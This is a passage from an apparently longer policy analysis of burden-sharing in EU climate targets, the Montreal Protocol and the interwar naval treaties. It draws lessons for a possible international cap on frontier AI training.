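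## How the European Union divides its climate target

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the European Union's 15 members at the time could meet their 8 percent cut jointly, so they had to decide how to share it. In June 1998 their environment ministers agreed on unequal targets. Luxembourg had to cut its emissions by 28 percent from 1990 levels, and Germany and Denmark by 21 percent each. France and Finland only had to keep theirs at the 1990 level. Portugal could emit 27 percent more, Greece 25 percent, Spain 15 percent, Ireland 13 percent and Sweden 4 percent. Germany was by far the largest emitter, and its cut alone accounted for roughly six of the eight percentage points.

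The Union has since set new national targets in 2009, 2018 and 2023. They are still very unequal, but no member has left because of them.

### The Triptych calculation

In 1996 the cuts that members offered added up to only 3 percent. The Dutch government, which was about to chair the Union's meetings, hired researchers at Utrecht University to help. *European experiences with burden sharing in climate change* (Phylipsen and Blok, 2013), written by two of those researchers, describes the work. Governments kept giving three reasons for lenient treatment: their countries had a lot of heavy industry, depended on coal, or were poor and needed to grow. The researchers therefore divided each country's carbon dioxide emissions into three parts and applied a common set of rules to each. They called the method the Triptych, after a painting in three panels.

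Börner (2007), in *Greenhouse gas burden sharing within the European Union*, sets out the assumptions:

1. **Power generation.** Electricity output grows by 1.9 percent a year in the four poorest members (Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain) and by 0.9 percent elsewhere. By 2010 coal use falls to 50 percent of its 1990 level in Germany, 65 percent in Britain and Denmark, and 70 percent in the rest. Oil falls to 70 percent everywhere, renewable energy grows, each country follows its own nuclear plans, and natural gas fills the gap.
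2. **Heavy industry.** Output grows by 2.1 percent a year in the four poorest members and 1.1 percent elsewhere. Every country improves its energy efficiency at the same rate, 0.7 percent a year until 1995 and 1.5 percent after that, and moves slowly to cleaner fuels.
3. **Everything else**, mainly homes, transport, services, farming and light industry. Emissions per person converge in a straight line on 3 tonnes by 2030, which is 30 percent below the 1990 average.

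In the third part, Germany emitted about 5.3 tonnes per person in 1990. By 2010, halfway to 2030, it should have been halfway to 3 tonnes, at about 4.2. Multiplying by a projected population of 83.6 million gives an allowance of about 350 million tonnes. Portugal started at about 1.5 tonnes per person, so the same rule let it grow. Adding the three parts gives the national figure, which was the only one that was meant to count. Phylipsen and Blok's main case gave these allowances for 2010, in millions of tonnes, with the change from 1990 in brackets:

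| | Germany | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Power generation | 272.0 (−27.3%) | 16.8 (+14.5%) |
| Heavy industry | 145.7 (−22.1%) | 9.7 (+12.3%) |
| Everything else | 352.9 (−16.5%) | 19.6 (+28.0%) |
| Total | 770.7 (−21.7%) | 46.1 (+19.4%) |

The researchers presented such results to the negotiators at a workshop and recalculated them on the spot when someone raised a special circumstance, such as being an island or heating truck cabins in Nordic winters. Most governments had arrived convinced that their circumstances entitled them to emit more, which left few countries to emit less. The negotiators also anonymously wrote down what they thought each country should contribute, so each could see what the others expected of it.

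In March 1997 the members agreed on national targets that added up to a 10 percent cut. Ireland changed its first offer by about 20 percentage points, while France, Greece and Portugal hardly changed theirs. Phylipsen and Blok credit the Triptych with much of this progress, though they helped to design it. The promise was also less demanding than it looked, because it depended on other industrialised states accepting similar cuts.

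The other states did not, and after Kyoto the members had to divide a smaller target. Börner calls the Triptych the basis of the final deal. According to Phylipsen and Blok, however, the British government, which by then held the chair, did not use their new calculations and pressed the states that seemed to have conceded least. The final figures fit their account better. The formula helped governments accept that targets would differ, but they set the numbers by bargaining. Under the Triptych, Greece would have cut its emissions by about 4 percent and France by 13 percent, but the final deal allowed Greece an increase of 25 percent and required no cut from France. European Sources Online (1998) reported that Germany's cut shrank from 25 to 21 percent and the Netherlands' from 10 to 6, while Britain's grew from 10 to about 12.

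### Targets by GDP per head

In 2005 the Union opened a carbon market for power stations and heavy industry. The market worked badly because national limits differed widely, so the Union later gave these sectors a common cap. The common cap removed two of the three Triptych parts from the national targets. The remaining emissions, mostly from transport, buildings, farming, small industry and waste, come under what the Union calls Effort Sharing. The first Effort Sharing law, passed in 2009, required these emissions to fall by 10 percent between 2005 and 2020.

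The European Commission, the Union's executive, considered four ways of dividing the emissions cut. Cutting emissions wherever it was cheapest would have cost poor members the most relative to their income, and an equal percentage cut would have had a similar effect. Equal emissions per person would have set some countries impossible targets. The Commission chose to base targets on GDP per head. Bulgaria, the poorest member, could increase its emissions by 20 percent, a country at the Union's average income had to cut by 12 percent, and the richest had to cut by 20 percent. The other countries' targets lay on straight lines between these three points.

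Poland's GDP per head in 2005 was about €6,400, compared with about €2,800 in Bulgaria and an EU average of €22,500. Poland was therefore 18 percent of the way from Bulgaria to the average. Targets tighten by 32 percentage points over that range, and 18 percent of 32 is about 6, so Poland's target was 6 points stricter than Bulgaria's and allowed a 14 percent increase in emissions. Germany, at about €27,200, was 28 percent of the way from the average to Ireland, at about €39,000. Its target was therefore 2 points stricter than the target at average GDP per head, which meant a 14 percent cut. Both results match the targets in the law.

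For 2030, government leaders kept the formula but set national targets ranging from no cut to a 40 percent cut (Öko-Institut 2016). They also adjusted the targets of countries with above-average incomes to reflect the cost of cutting emissions there. Ireland gained most from this adjustment. Based on income alone, its target would have been a 39 percent cut, but it was set at 30 percent because emissions from its large cattle industry are expensive to reduce. In 2023 the Union raised the overall cut to 40 percent and the national range to between 10 and 50 percent.

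| | 1998 agreement | Target for 2020 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | −28% | −20% | −50% |
| Germany | −21% | −14% | −50% |
| Ireland | +13% | −20% | −42% |
| Spain | +15% | −10% | −37.7% |
| Portugal | +27% | +1% | −28.7% |
| Poland | not a member | +14% | −17.7% |
| Bulgaria | not a member | +20% | −10% |

The first column covers all emissions and is measured from 1990, while the other two cover only the Effort Sharing sectors and are measured from 2005. Even with these differences, Ireland's position changed considerably. In 1998 it was one of the five countries allowed to increase their emissions, but after a decade of rapid economic growth, its 2020 target was among the strictest in the Union. Kyoto's fixed list had no way to tighten a country's target as it grew richer.

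Each country receives an annual emissions allocation in tonnes. It can save what it doesn't use, borrow a limited amount from the following year, or trade with other members. The targets therefore have more effect on who pays for cuts than on where emissions fall. In its 2008 modelling, the Commission found that shifting the burden towards rich members barely changed the total cost.

If a country exceeds its limit and doesn't cover the excess, the Union counts 1.08 times the excess against it the next year. Kyoto used a higher multiplier, 1.3, but states could bargain over their next allowances. The Union leaves less room for this because it fixes annual limits years ahead, but only through 2030, as it has not yet set national limits for the following decade.

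### Who missed and who bought

The group at first looked likely to miss its target for the first period. Börner reported projections from 2006 that put its emissions in 2010 only 0.6 percent below the 1990 level under existing policies. Only Britain and Sweden were on course, and Spain was heading for 36 percentage points above its target. Börner attributed the shortfall mainly to the poorer members growing faster than the Triptych assumed. A recession and further policies then reduced emissions more than projected, and the 15 members achieved a cut of 11.7 percent at home, according to the European Commission. Every member complied, though Austria, Denmark, Luxembourg and Spain had to buy units to do so.

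From 2013 to 2020 every member complied again, and the Union's emissions in the Effort Sharing sectors fell by well over the required 10 percent. Malta repeatedly exceeded its limit and bought allocations from Bulgaria. Germany bought about 11 million tonnes from Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Hungary. Ireland bought about 4 million tonnes from Slovakia for about €3 million, or less than a euro a tonne, so missing a target cost almost nothing. The record up to 2020 is therefore another case of full compliance with undemanding limits.

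The current period is more demanding. The European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026) projects a cut of about 38.5 percent by 2030, against the target of 40. *Chapter 3* of the previous year's report shows ten members exceeding their limits at some point. Cyprus, Croatia, Italy and Romania do so by 2025, and Austria, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Malta and Sweden after that. The largest gaps in 2030 are in Germany, Ireland and Malta, while Bulgaria, Greece and Portugal do better than required.

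The Commission nevertheless expected the other 17 members to have enough spare allocations to cover every gap, with 125 to 175 million tonnes left over. That forecast assumes that governments carry out all the policies they have planned. Emissions in these sectors barely changed in 2024 and 2025, and in 2024 the Union exceeded its combined limit for the first time, by 1.6 percent. Table.Media's *Effort sharing* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Germany's Council of Experts on Climate Change forecast a larger German shortfall than before.

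The cost of these shortfalls depends mainly on the price of allocations, which is unknown because governments negotiate the sales privately. Transport & Environment (2024), a campaign group, put Germany's possible bill at about €16 billion, assuming a price of €129 a tonne. At the price Ireland paid Slovakia, the same tonnage would cost about €90 million. In 2025 Ireland's official fiscal and climate advisers put the country's possible costs at €8 billion to €26 billion, including those of missing separate targets for renewable energy and land use. The bills could be far smaller if the surplus is as large as the Commission expects, but if many governments fall short of their plans, there may not be enough allocations to buy.

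The first compliance check is due in 2027 and the second in 2032. Until these checks, it will not be clear whether rich members will pay large sums to poorer ones when a formula requires it.

### Why the division held

Part of the explanation is that the early targets were easy for some of the states that had to cut most. Germany's emissions fell when East German industry closed or modernised after reunification. But the Union also had several advantages that Kyoto lacked.

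The targets are Union law, so the Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. The Court has never fined a member for missing one of these targets, and the procedure takes years. The consequences of leaving the Union probably matter more. A member cannot drop its climate target without giving up its place in the single market, whereas Canada could leave the Kyoto Protocol and lose almost nothing else. P is therefore very large for Union members in the condition for staying in an agreement.

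The side payments come from the Union's shared budget. When governments negotiated the 1998 deal, the Union was already paying for transport and environmental projects in members with incomes below 90 percent of the average. Poorer members later received an extra share of the income from carbon permits. In 2008, governments also negotiated the national targets as one package with the carbon market and renewable energy. Eastern European governments feared the cost, and the others won their support by allowing more free permits for industry and power stations and more use of foreign credits. The national targets stayed as proposed. Some reluctant western members benefited from the choice of 2005 as the base year, because their emissions had risen sharply since 1990.

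Regular updates to the formula seem to explain more of why the Union did better than Kyoto than tradable surpluses do. Members that missed their targets could buy surpluses cheaply, but Kyoto had tradable surpluses too. The updates moved Ireland and Spain out of the group allowed to increase emissions, so richer members could see that the concessions were temporary. The Union can also make such changes by majority vote. Poland opposed the 2023 revision and challenged it in court, but the stricter target still applied to it.

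Canada's experience suggests that courts and a common budget are not enough to secure agreement on dividing a climate target. The federal government commissioned a Triptych study to divide Canada's Kyoto target among the provinces, and used the results in talks with them. The richest carbon-heavy provinces refused, and each province followed its own plan. Phylipsen and Blok found that interest in such formulas usually came from those who expected to gain. By contrast, the European Union's richer members had already accepted that poorer ones should catch up, and were paying towards it.

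Norway and Iceland, which are outside the Union, have agreed to apply the 2018 version of the Effort Sharing rules. But they take part in the single market, so they too have much to lose from a dispute with the Union.

The United States and China have no common court or budget, and neither would accept being outvoted. They could still link a limit on AI to trade or other disputes and write a formula that recalculates each side's burden on fixed dates. Without majority voting, the recalculation would have to be automatic, because otherwise the state about to lose from it could refuse.

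## The Montreal Protocol on ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which sits in the upper atmosphere and blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. It began with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The treaty divides its burden mainly by time. Every state must give up the same chemicals, but developing states may do so later, and rich states pay the extra costs developing states face. No common court enforces the treaty, yet every member of the United Nations belongs to it. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, says ozone-depleting substances have been reduced by 99.5 percent.

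### One end point and two timetables

The protocol's first limits were modest. The original Article 2 required each state to freeze its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by 50 percent from mid-1998. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so the limits also bind states without a chemical industry. Governments tightened the schedule in 1990 and 1992. The consolidated text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets the limit for developed states at zero from 1996, except for uses the parties agree are essential.

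The grace period is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*. A developing state could delay each step by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head of the main CFCs and halons, which are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The United States was consuming more than a kilogram per head. During the delay a developing state could increase its consumption, but not beyond 0.3 kilograms per head. The two timetables for CFCs ended up like this:

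| | Developed states | Developing states |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Consumption in 1986 | Average for 1995–1997, or 0.3 kg per head if that is lower |
| Freeze | 1989 | 1999 |
| Main cuts | 75% from 1994 | 50% from 2005, 85% from 2007 |
| Zero | 1996 | 2010 |

The last gap is fourteen years because the developing states' delay runs from the 1990 schedule, under which developed states would have stopped in 2000. Developed states later brought their own date forward to 1996 but did not change the date for developing states.

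A delay like this could have undone the treaty. China and India had about 1.9 billion people in 1987, so at 0.3 kilograms per head they could have consumed some 570,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world used in 1986. The starting level created another risk, because a state that consumed more in 1995–1997 got a larger allowance for the years after. The ceiling per head limited this only for states already close to it, and the main safeguard for the rest was money.

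### The Multilateral Fund

China and India would not join without financial help. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with a first three-year budget of $160 million that would rise to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires the Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the difference between what a state spends and what it would have spent anyway. A refrigerator factory that stops using CFCs needs new equipment to handle a different coolant, and for a while it may pay more for the coolant. The Fund covers these costs but not the factory's normal upkeep. It also refused to pay for converting CFC-based capacity that a firm installed after July 1995, so that nobody could build a plant in order to be paid to convert it.

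Rich states contribute to the fund in the proportions the UN uses to divide its budget, and the money must come on top of their other aid. Seven developed and seven developing states sit on the committee that spends it. If consensus fails, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a simple majority within each group. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a 1999 study, calls this equality of votes "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor states.

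The payments and the obligations depend on each other. Article 5 states that developing states' ability to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. A state that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because of inadequate help may notify the secretariat, and the other parties cannot open a case against it until they have met to consider the problem. Kyoto offered developing states no comparable bargain. The Fund, in turn, came to pay for large national programmes in instalments, releasing each one after checking that the state had met its target for the previous period.

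By 2014 the Fund had provided more than $3 billion, according to a UN Environment Programme report on that year's meeting. The parties have since approved their largest three-year budget, just under $1 billion for 2024 to 2026.

### Trade with outsiders

In addition to payments that made joining cheaper, the protocol used trade bans to raise the cost of staying out. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* bans members from importing the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990, and from exporting them to non-members starting in 1993. Members also had to stop importing listed products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-members. They were required to consider a third ban, on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that customs officers could not enforce it.

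A state outside the protocol is exempt from the trade bans if it can show that it follows the rules, and the parties applied this exemption to Colombia in 1992. A member that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical is treated as a non-member for that chemical. Britain's Global Atmosphere Division explained in an official memo of the early 1990s that, as a result, states that had not ratified the 1990 amendment or sent in their data by 12 May 1993 would face a ban on trade in the chemicals the amendment had added.

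Barrett, whose model of self-enforcing agreements appears above, regards the trade bans as the main reason that membership became universal. A threat to stop trading is often not credible, because carrying it out also hurts the state that makes it. But the treaty's members had their own reason to carry it out, since the ban prevented factories from moving to states outside the treaty. The threat also grew with membership, because an outsider lost more customers as more of its trading partners joined, until it had lost nearly all of them.

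### Changing the schedule and handling breaches

Adding a chemical to the Protocol's controls requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. Speeding up the phase-out schedule for a chemical already controlled requires an "adjustment", which normally binds every party six months after the UN Secretary-General sends out the decision. Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority of parties that together accounted for at least half of consumption, so the largest users could block it. The 1990 amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for majorities of both developed and developing states.

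The parties have never held a vote under either rule, or on any other subject, according to the *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. The possibility of a vote probably still matters, because a state that holds out knows the others could outvote it. In 2007 the parties moved developing states' deadline for phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less damaging replacement for CFCs, from 2040 to 2030. They did this through an adjustment, so no parliament had to approve the change.

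A state that exceeds its limits comes before an Implementation Committee of ten parties. Another member, the secretariat or the state itself can raise the matter. The committee usually negotiates a plan with annual targets and recommends it to the full meeting, which can offer help, issue a warning or suspend the state's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals. The meeting first agreed on these options in 1992 but did not suspend a member's trade until November 2025, when it cut off North Korea's trade in HCFCs. By then, UN sanctions had made it very difficult to send North Korea the equipment that the Fund would normally provide.

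Developing states have complied well, though not from the start. Several, including Albania, Bolivia, Libya and Namibia, exceeded the freeze that began in 1999 and then accepted plans of this kind. Legal consumption of CFCs in developing states fell from more than 150,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s to almost nothing by 2010. The treaty's scientific panel expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

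### Russia and its neighbours

The other parties learned of the post-Soviet breaches from the governments themselves. In May 1995, Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland said they could not stop using CFCs by January 1996. The protocol classed them as developed states, so they had no grace period and no access to the Fund, and their economies had collapsed since the Soviet Union accepted the treaty. Russia also still produced large amounts of CFCs, and smugglers were selling Russian CFCs in the United States and western Europe.

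Russia announced that it wanted extra years to comply, but the Implementation Committee treated the announcement as a self-reported breach. In December 1995, over Russia's objection, the parties asked it for a detailed timetable and restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals. They also supported its request for money from the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries. The facility required applicants to ratify the 1990 amendment first, and it considered the committee's view of their plans. It eventually spent roughly $160 million on former communist states.

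Russian factories kept producing ozone-depleting chemicals, so a group of donor governments paid to close them. Production stopped at the end of 2000, five years late. Most of the other states in breach, including the Baltic states and several in Central Asia, followed their own agreed plans and met their limits again a few years later.

Chayes and Chayes could cite this as a breach caused by lack of capacity and ended by assistance. But the assistance came with conditions and alongside a limit on exports, so the case cannot show that assistance alone would have been enough. The protocol divided burdens according to a 1987 classification. That division failed where the classification had gone out of date, because a group of states had the obligations of rich countries without the means to meet them.

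### The unreported CFC-11

The second breach was unannounced. After 2010, countries reported almost no production of CFC-11, once the standard gas for blowing insulating foam. Its concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year as old foam and equipment ran out, but Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

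Two separate investigations found a source in China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers in 2018, and eighteen companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternative, which was becoming scarce as China phased out HCFCs. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues then used measurements from two islands, one South Korean and one Japanese, where the wind often carries air from China. By running weather models backwards, they estimated in 2019 that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase.

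China's government inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of their owners. Emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019, and global emissions fell sharply that year. The other parties put pressure on China in their meetings but never formally found it in breach. Publicity and domestic enforcement, without any of the treaty's penalties, seem to have ended the episode roughly seven years after it began and about one year after outsiders published the evidence.

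The reporting system had failed completely, because governments report only the production they know about and illegal factories do not declare theirs. The rest of the increase remains unexplained, partly because few monitoring stations can trace emissions from South America, Africa or much of Asia. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making other chemicals, now also exceed the reported figures. At a meeting in November 2026, the parties asked for more analysis but failed to agree on new monitoring stations. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that possible host countries were worried about legal liability and control of their data.

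A compute cap would be harder to verify than the limits on CFCs. Every tonne of CFC-11 ends up in the same atmosphere, where a few instruments can detect it years later. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to find the chips or the data centre.

### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs, do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. On 15 October 2016, after seven years of talks, the parties agreed in Kigali to reduce them too. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) estimates that HFC emissions would otherwise have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050, and that the cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

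Two timetables were no longer enough. India and the Gulf states expected demand for air conditioning to grow quickly and wanted more time, and Russia and some of its neighbours wanted an easier start. The result was four groups:

| | Starting level | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed states | HFC average for 2011–2013, plus 15% of the HCFC starting level | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut in 2036 |
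| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | The same average, plus 25% | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Most developing states, including China | HFC average for 2020–2022, plus 65% | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | HFC average for 2024–2026, plus 65% | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut in 2047 |

The HFC starting level includes a share of HCFCs because many states were still moving from HCFCs to HFCs and needed a higher limit to finish the switch. This share makes the first limits loose. For example, a developing state in the larger group might have used 60 units of HFCs a year in 2020–2022 and have an HCFC starting level of 40 (invented figures, with both gases measured by their effect on the climate). Its HFC starting level would be 60 plus 65 percent of 40, or 86, so it could increase its HFC use by 43 percent and still comply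 with the freeze.

By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and almost all had met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Developing states' consumption began falling in 2023, before their freeze took effect. That could reflect early progress or unusually high purchases in the years used to set the starting level, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals. Most developing states face their first real test in 2029, when their limit drops to 10 percent below the starting level.

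The United States Senate also approved the amendment, by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, whereas it never voted on the Kyoto Protocol. The amendment bound China as well as the United States, although China had later deadlines, and American manufacturers of air conditioners supported it because they already sold the replacements. But the senators also told the government to seek China's reclassification as a developed country, which would have given China earlier deadlines and ended its access to the Fund. The United States proposed this, but failed. The protocol has no rule for when a developing country should be reclassified, and China, now by far the largest producer of these chemicals, keeps the status it received when it joined.

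Funding has become more contentious. The treaty's expert panel put the Fund's needs for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties settled on $695 million after negotiating into the early hours of 7 November 2026. Only $360 million of this is new, and the rest is left over from earlier budgets. Many delegates said the total fell short of what developing states need.

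The donors' case is stronger than it appears from the headline figures. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States objected in July that the panel had calculated costs from the maximum states are allowed to consume rather than from what they actually consume. The United States and Australia added that the previous budget had been far larger than needed. The large unspent sum supports their case, though money can also go unspent because small states lack the staff to prepare projects. If the donors are wrong, developing states will be able to invoke the clause that links their obligations to the funding, just as their first cuts fall due.

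Other arrangements have also come under strain. A dispute over one seat left the Implementation Committee without a confirmed membership from November 2025 until an extraordinary meeting in July 2026. The secretariat has also warned that its cash will fall below the required reserve by 2031. Still, American officials took part in the July meeting, six months after their government left the Paris Agreement.

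### Which explanation fits

The protocol combined almost everything that might make states restrain themselves, so its success does not show which parts mattered. The United States had unusually strong reasons of its own to cut CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency, in estimates Barrett cites in his later work, put the cost to the country at about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined in. The benefit figures depend heavily on how economists value lives saved decades later, but even if they were ten times too high, the benefits of acting alone would still be well above the cost. In the condition for staying in an agreement, C was therefore negative for the United States, the leader, once its own gains were counted, and it needed neither payments nor threats.

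James Murdoch and Todd Sandler tested a version of this in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997). They examined how much countries cut CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty required any reduction, and found a pattern consistent with each country following its own interests. Richer countries, for example, cut more. This suggests that the modest targets of 1987 required much of what rich states would have done anyway, as Downs and colleagues would predict. The study provides little evidence about the complete ban that followed, or about developing states, most of which did not begin to cut until a decade later.

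The early cuts were also easier because few companies made CFCs and substitutes were arriving. Fewer than twenty companies made most of the world's supply. The largest, the American firm DuPont, earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs and was well placed to sell the replacements. It opposed controls until 1986, then supported an international limit, and in 1988 promised to stop production. The effects of having few producers and new substitutes are very hard to separate from each other or from the effect of American interests, because everything happened within a few years and in a few countries, which leaves no comparison group.

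Cheap substitutes were partly a result of the agreement. DuPont had shelved much of its research on substitutes around 1980, when it expected no regulation, and resumed it when limits looked likely. In the CFC-11 episode, by contrast, the legal alternative cost more, and some firms went back to the banned chemical even though their government had taken money to eliminate it.

For developing states, the main candidate explanations are payments and trade bans. Timing does not show which mattered more, because the import ban began and the parties created the Fund in the same year, 1990. India, for example, faced both at once. Three less typical cases help a little in distinguishing their effects.

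Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it received nothing from the Fund. But it exported refrigerators and electronics to members, and it ended CFC consumption in 1996, on the rich states' timetable. The trade threat can evidently work without payments on an economy that depends on exports. Kigali is a partial test of payments without a trade threat, because its ban on trading HFCs with outsiders does not start until 2033. Most developing states ratified it when funding was available and no trade penalty was yet in force, although they knew that one was coming. The post-Soviet states, which were already members, complied only after they received money, but they faced export restrictions too.

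These cases suggest that either instrument can bring in some states, and that poor states need money to comply after joining. They don't show how large the membership would have been with only one instrument. That question hardly matters for most small countries, which imported a few tonnes of CFCs a year and gave up very little. China and India mattered most, and both instruments applied to them.

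An AI agreement could copy the trade bans by restricting chip sales, as Belfield proposes, but the leading country's incentives would be harder to reproduce. The United States benefited from cutting its own CFC emissions whatever other countries did, and its largest producer had a replacement to sell. A state that stops training frontier models gets little protection if other states can still train them, and its firms have no harmless substitute to sell.

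## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The naval treaties between the world wars were closer to a cap on frontier AI than the climate and ozone treaties were, because they fixed how strong each rival could be compared with the others. The climate and ozone treaties divided the work of reaching a common goal. Under the first naval treaty, signed in 1922, Japan was allowed three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. The treaty was in force for more than thirteen years, but Japan ended it on the first date its terms allowed. Five years later, Japan was at war with both countries.

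### The 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began or planned expensive new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building capital ships and scrap 66 of them, some finished and some under construction, totalling nearly 1.9 million tons. The American share was the largest, at about 846,000 tons.

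Hughes based the ratio on existing strength and counted ships still under construction. Japanese experts wanted to count only finished ships, which would have given their country a larger share. They also refused to scrap their new battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes let them keep it, and in return the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two. The final limits are in the treaty text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922):

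| | Capital ships kept at first | Capital-ship limit (tons) | Aircraft-carrier limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship limits applied to the fleets that would exist once new ships had replaced old ones. With a few exceptions, no country could start a replacement for ten years, and no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. France and Italy each received a third of the American allowance. France resented having the same allowance as Italy, and neither country accepted the later limits on smaller ships.

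Japan accepted its lower ratio in exchange for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. The ban covered the American Philippines, Guam and Aleutian Islands, British Hong Kong, and Japan's outlying islands, including Formosa (now Taiwan). It did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would therefore have no well-equipped base near Japan, which made Japan safer in its own waters than the ratio alone would have made it.

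The treaty was to last until at least 31 December 1936. Any of the five parties could end it for all of them, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice. In the condition for staying in an agreement, p was 1, because a state that left could not hope that the others would keep restraining themselves.

### The two Katōs

Japan's delegates disagreed about whether this was a good bargain. The historian Sadao Asada, in Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, describes a contest between two admirals named Katō.

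Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, led Japan's delegation. He had drawn up its plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, but in 1919 he admitted to parliament that the country was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. He believed that industry and trade would decide a long war, and Japan had much less of both than the United States. A 60 percent ratio therefore limited a rival that could otherwise have built far more. He regarded avoiding war with America as the essence of national defence.

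Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, drew the opposite conclusion from American wealth. He argued that the United States could build ships quickly once a war began, so Japan needed a large fleet beforehand. He also held that every sovereign state had a right to equality, so the 70 percent he demanded was already a concession. On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, he shouted in tears that his war with America had begun.

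The difference between 60 and 70 percent mattered because the two navies planned for the same battle, and no ratio could give the Americans enough strength to attack and the Japanese enough to stop them. Japanese intelligence reported that American officers wanted at least a three-to-two advantage before sending their fleet across the Pacific, which meant a Japanese fleet no more than 67 percent the size of the American one. By that standard, the American fleet would be large enough to attack at a Japanese ratio of 60 percent, when it would be 1.67 times the size of Japan's, but too small at 70 percent, when it would be 1.43 times the size.

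Katō Tomosaburō overruled his subordinate but died in 1923. His view still had support in the navy in 1928, when a committee concluded that the Washington treaty was on the whole good for Japan because it held two much stronger economies to a fixed ratio. Later events support this conclusion. In 1940, after the limits had ended, the US Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships of all types in a single act, roughly four times Japan's old allowance for capital ships.

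Katō Kanji had better evidence for the 1920s, when the United States often built less than it was entitled to. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, Congress authorised eight large cruisers in the mid-1920s but at first funded only two. By 1930 Japan had 74 percent of American strength in smaller warships and more than 80 percent in heavy cruisers. An officer could reasonably think that the United States was building less to save money and that the treaty was restraining only Japan. A follower in AI might draw the same conclusion if the leader's training runs stayed well below a cap. It would then put a low value on B, the benefit it gets from the leader's restraint, and might discover its mistake only after leaving the agreement.

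### Competition in the ships left free

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers. The naval powers soon began building cruisers up to the maximum size. The treaty also set no limit on total submarine tonnage.

Japanese officers used this freedom to make up for their shortage of battleships. They planned to let the American fleet cross the Pacific and then defeat it near Japan. From 1923 they added an earlier stage, in which large, fast submarines would wear the fleet down during the crossing. They later gave heavy cruisers the same task and began to call them "semi-capital ships".

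The treaty also encouraged navies to build aircraft carriers. According to a U.S. Navy history, they had used nearly all of their battleship allowances but almost none of their carrier allowances. Each party could convert into carriers two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan converted two hulls into *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

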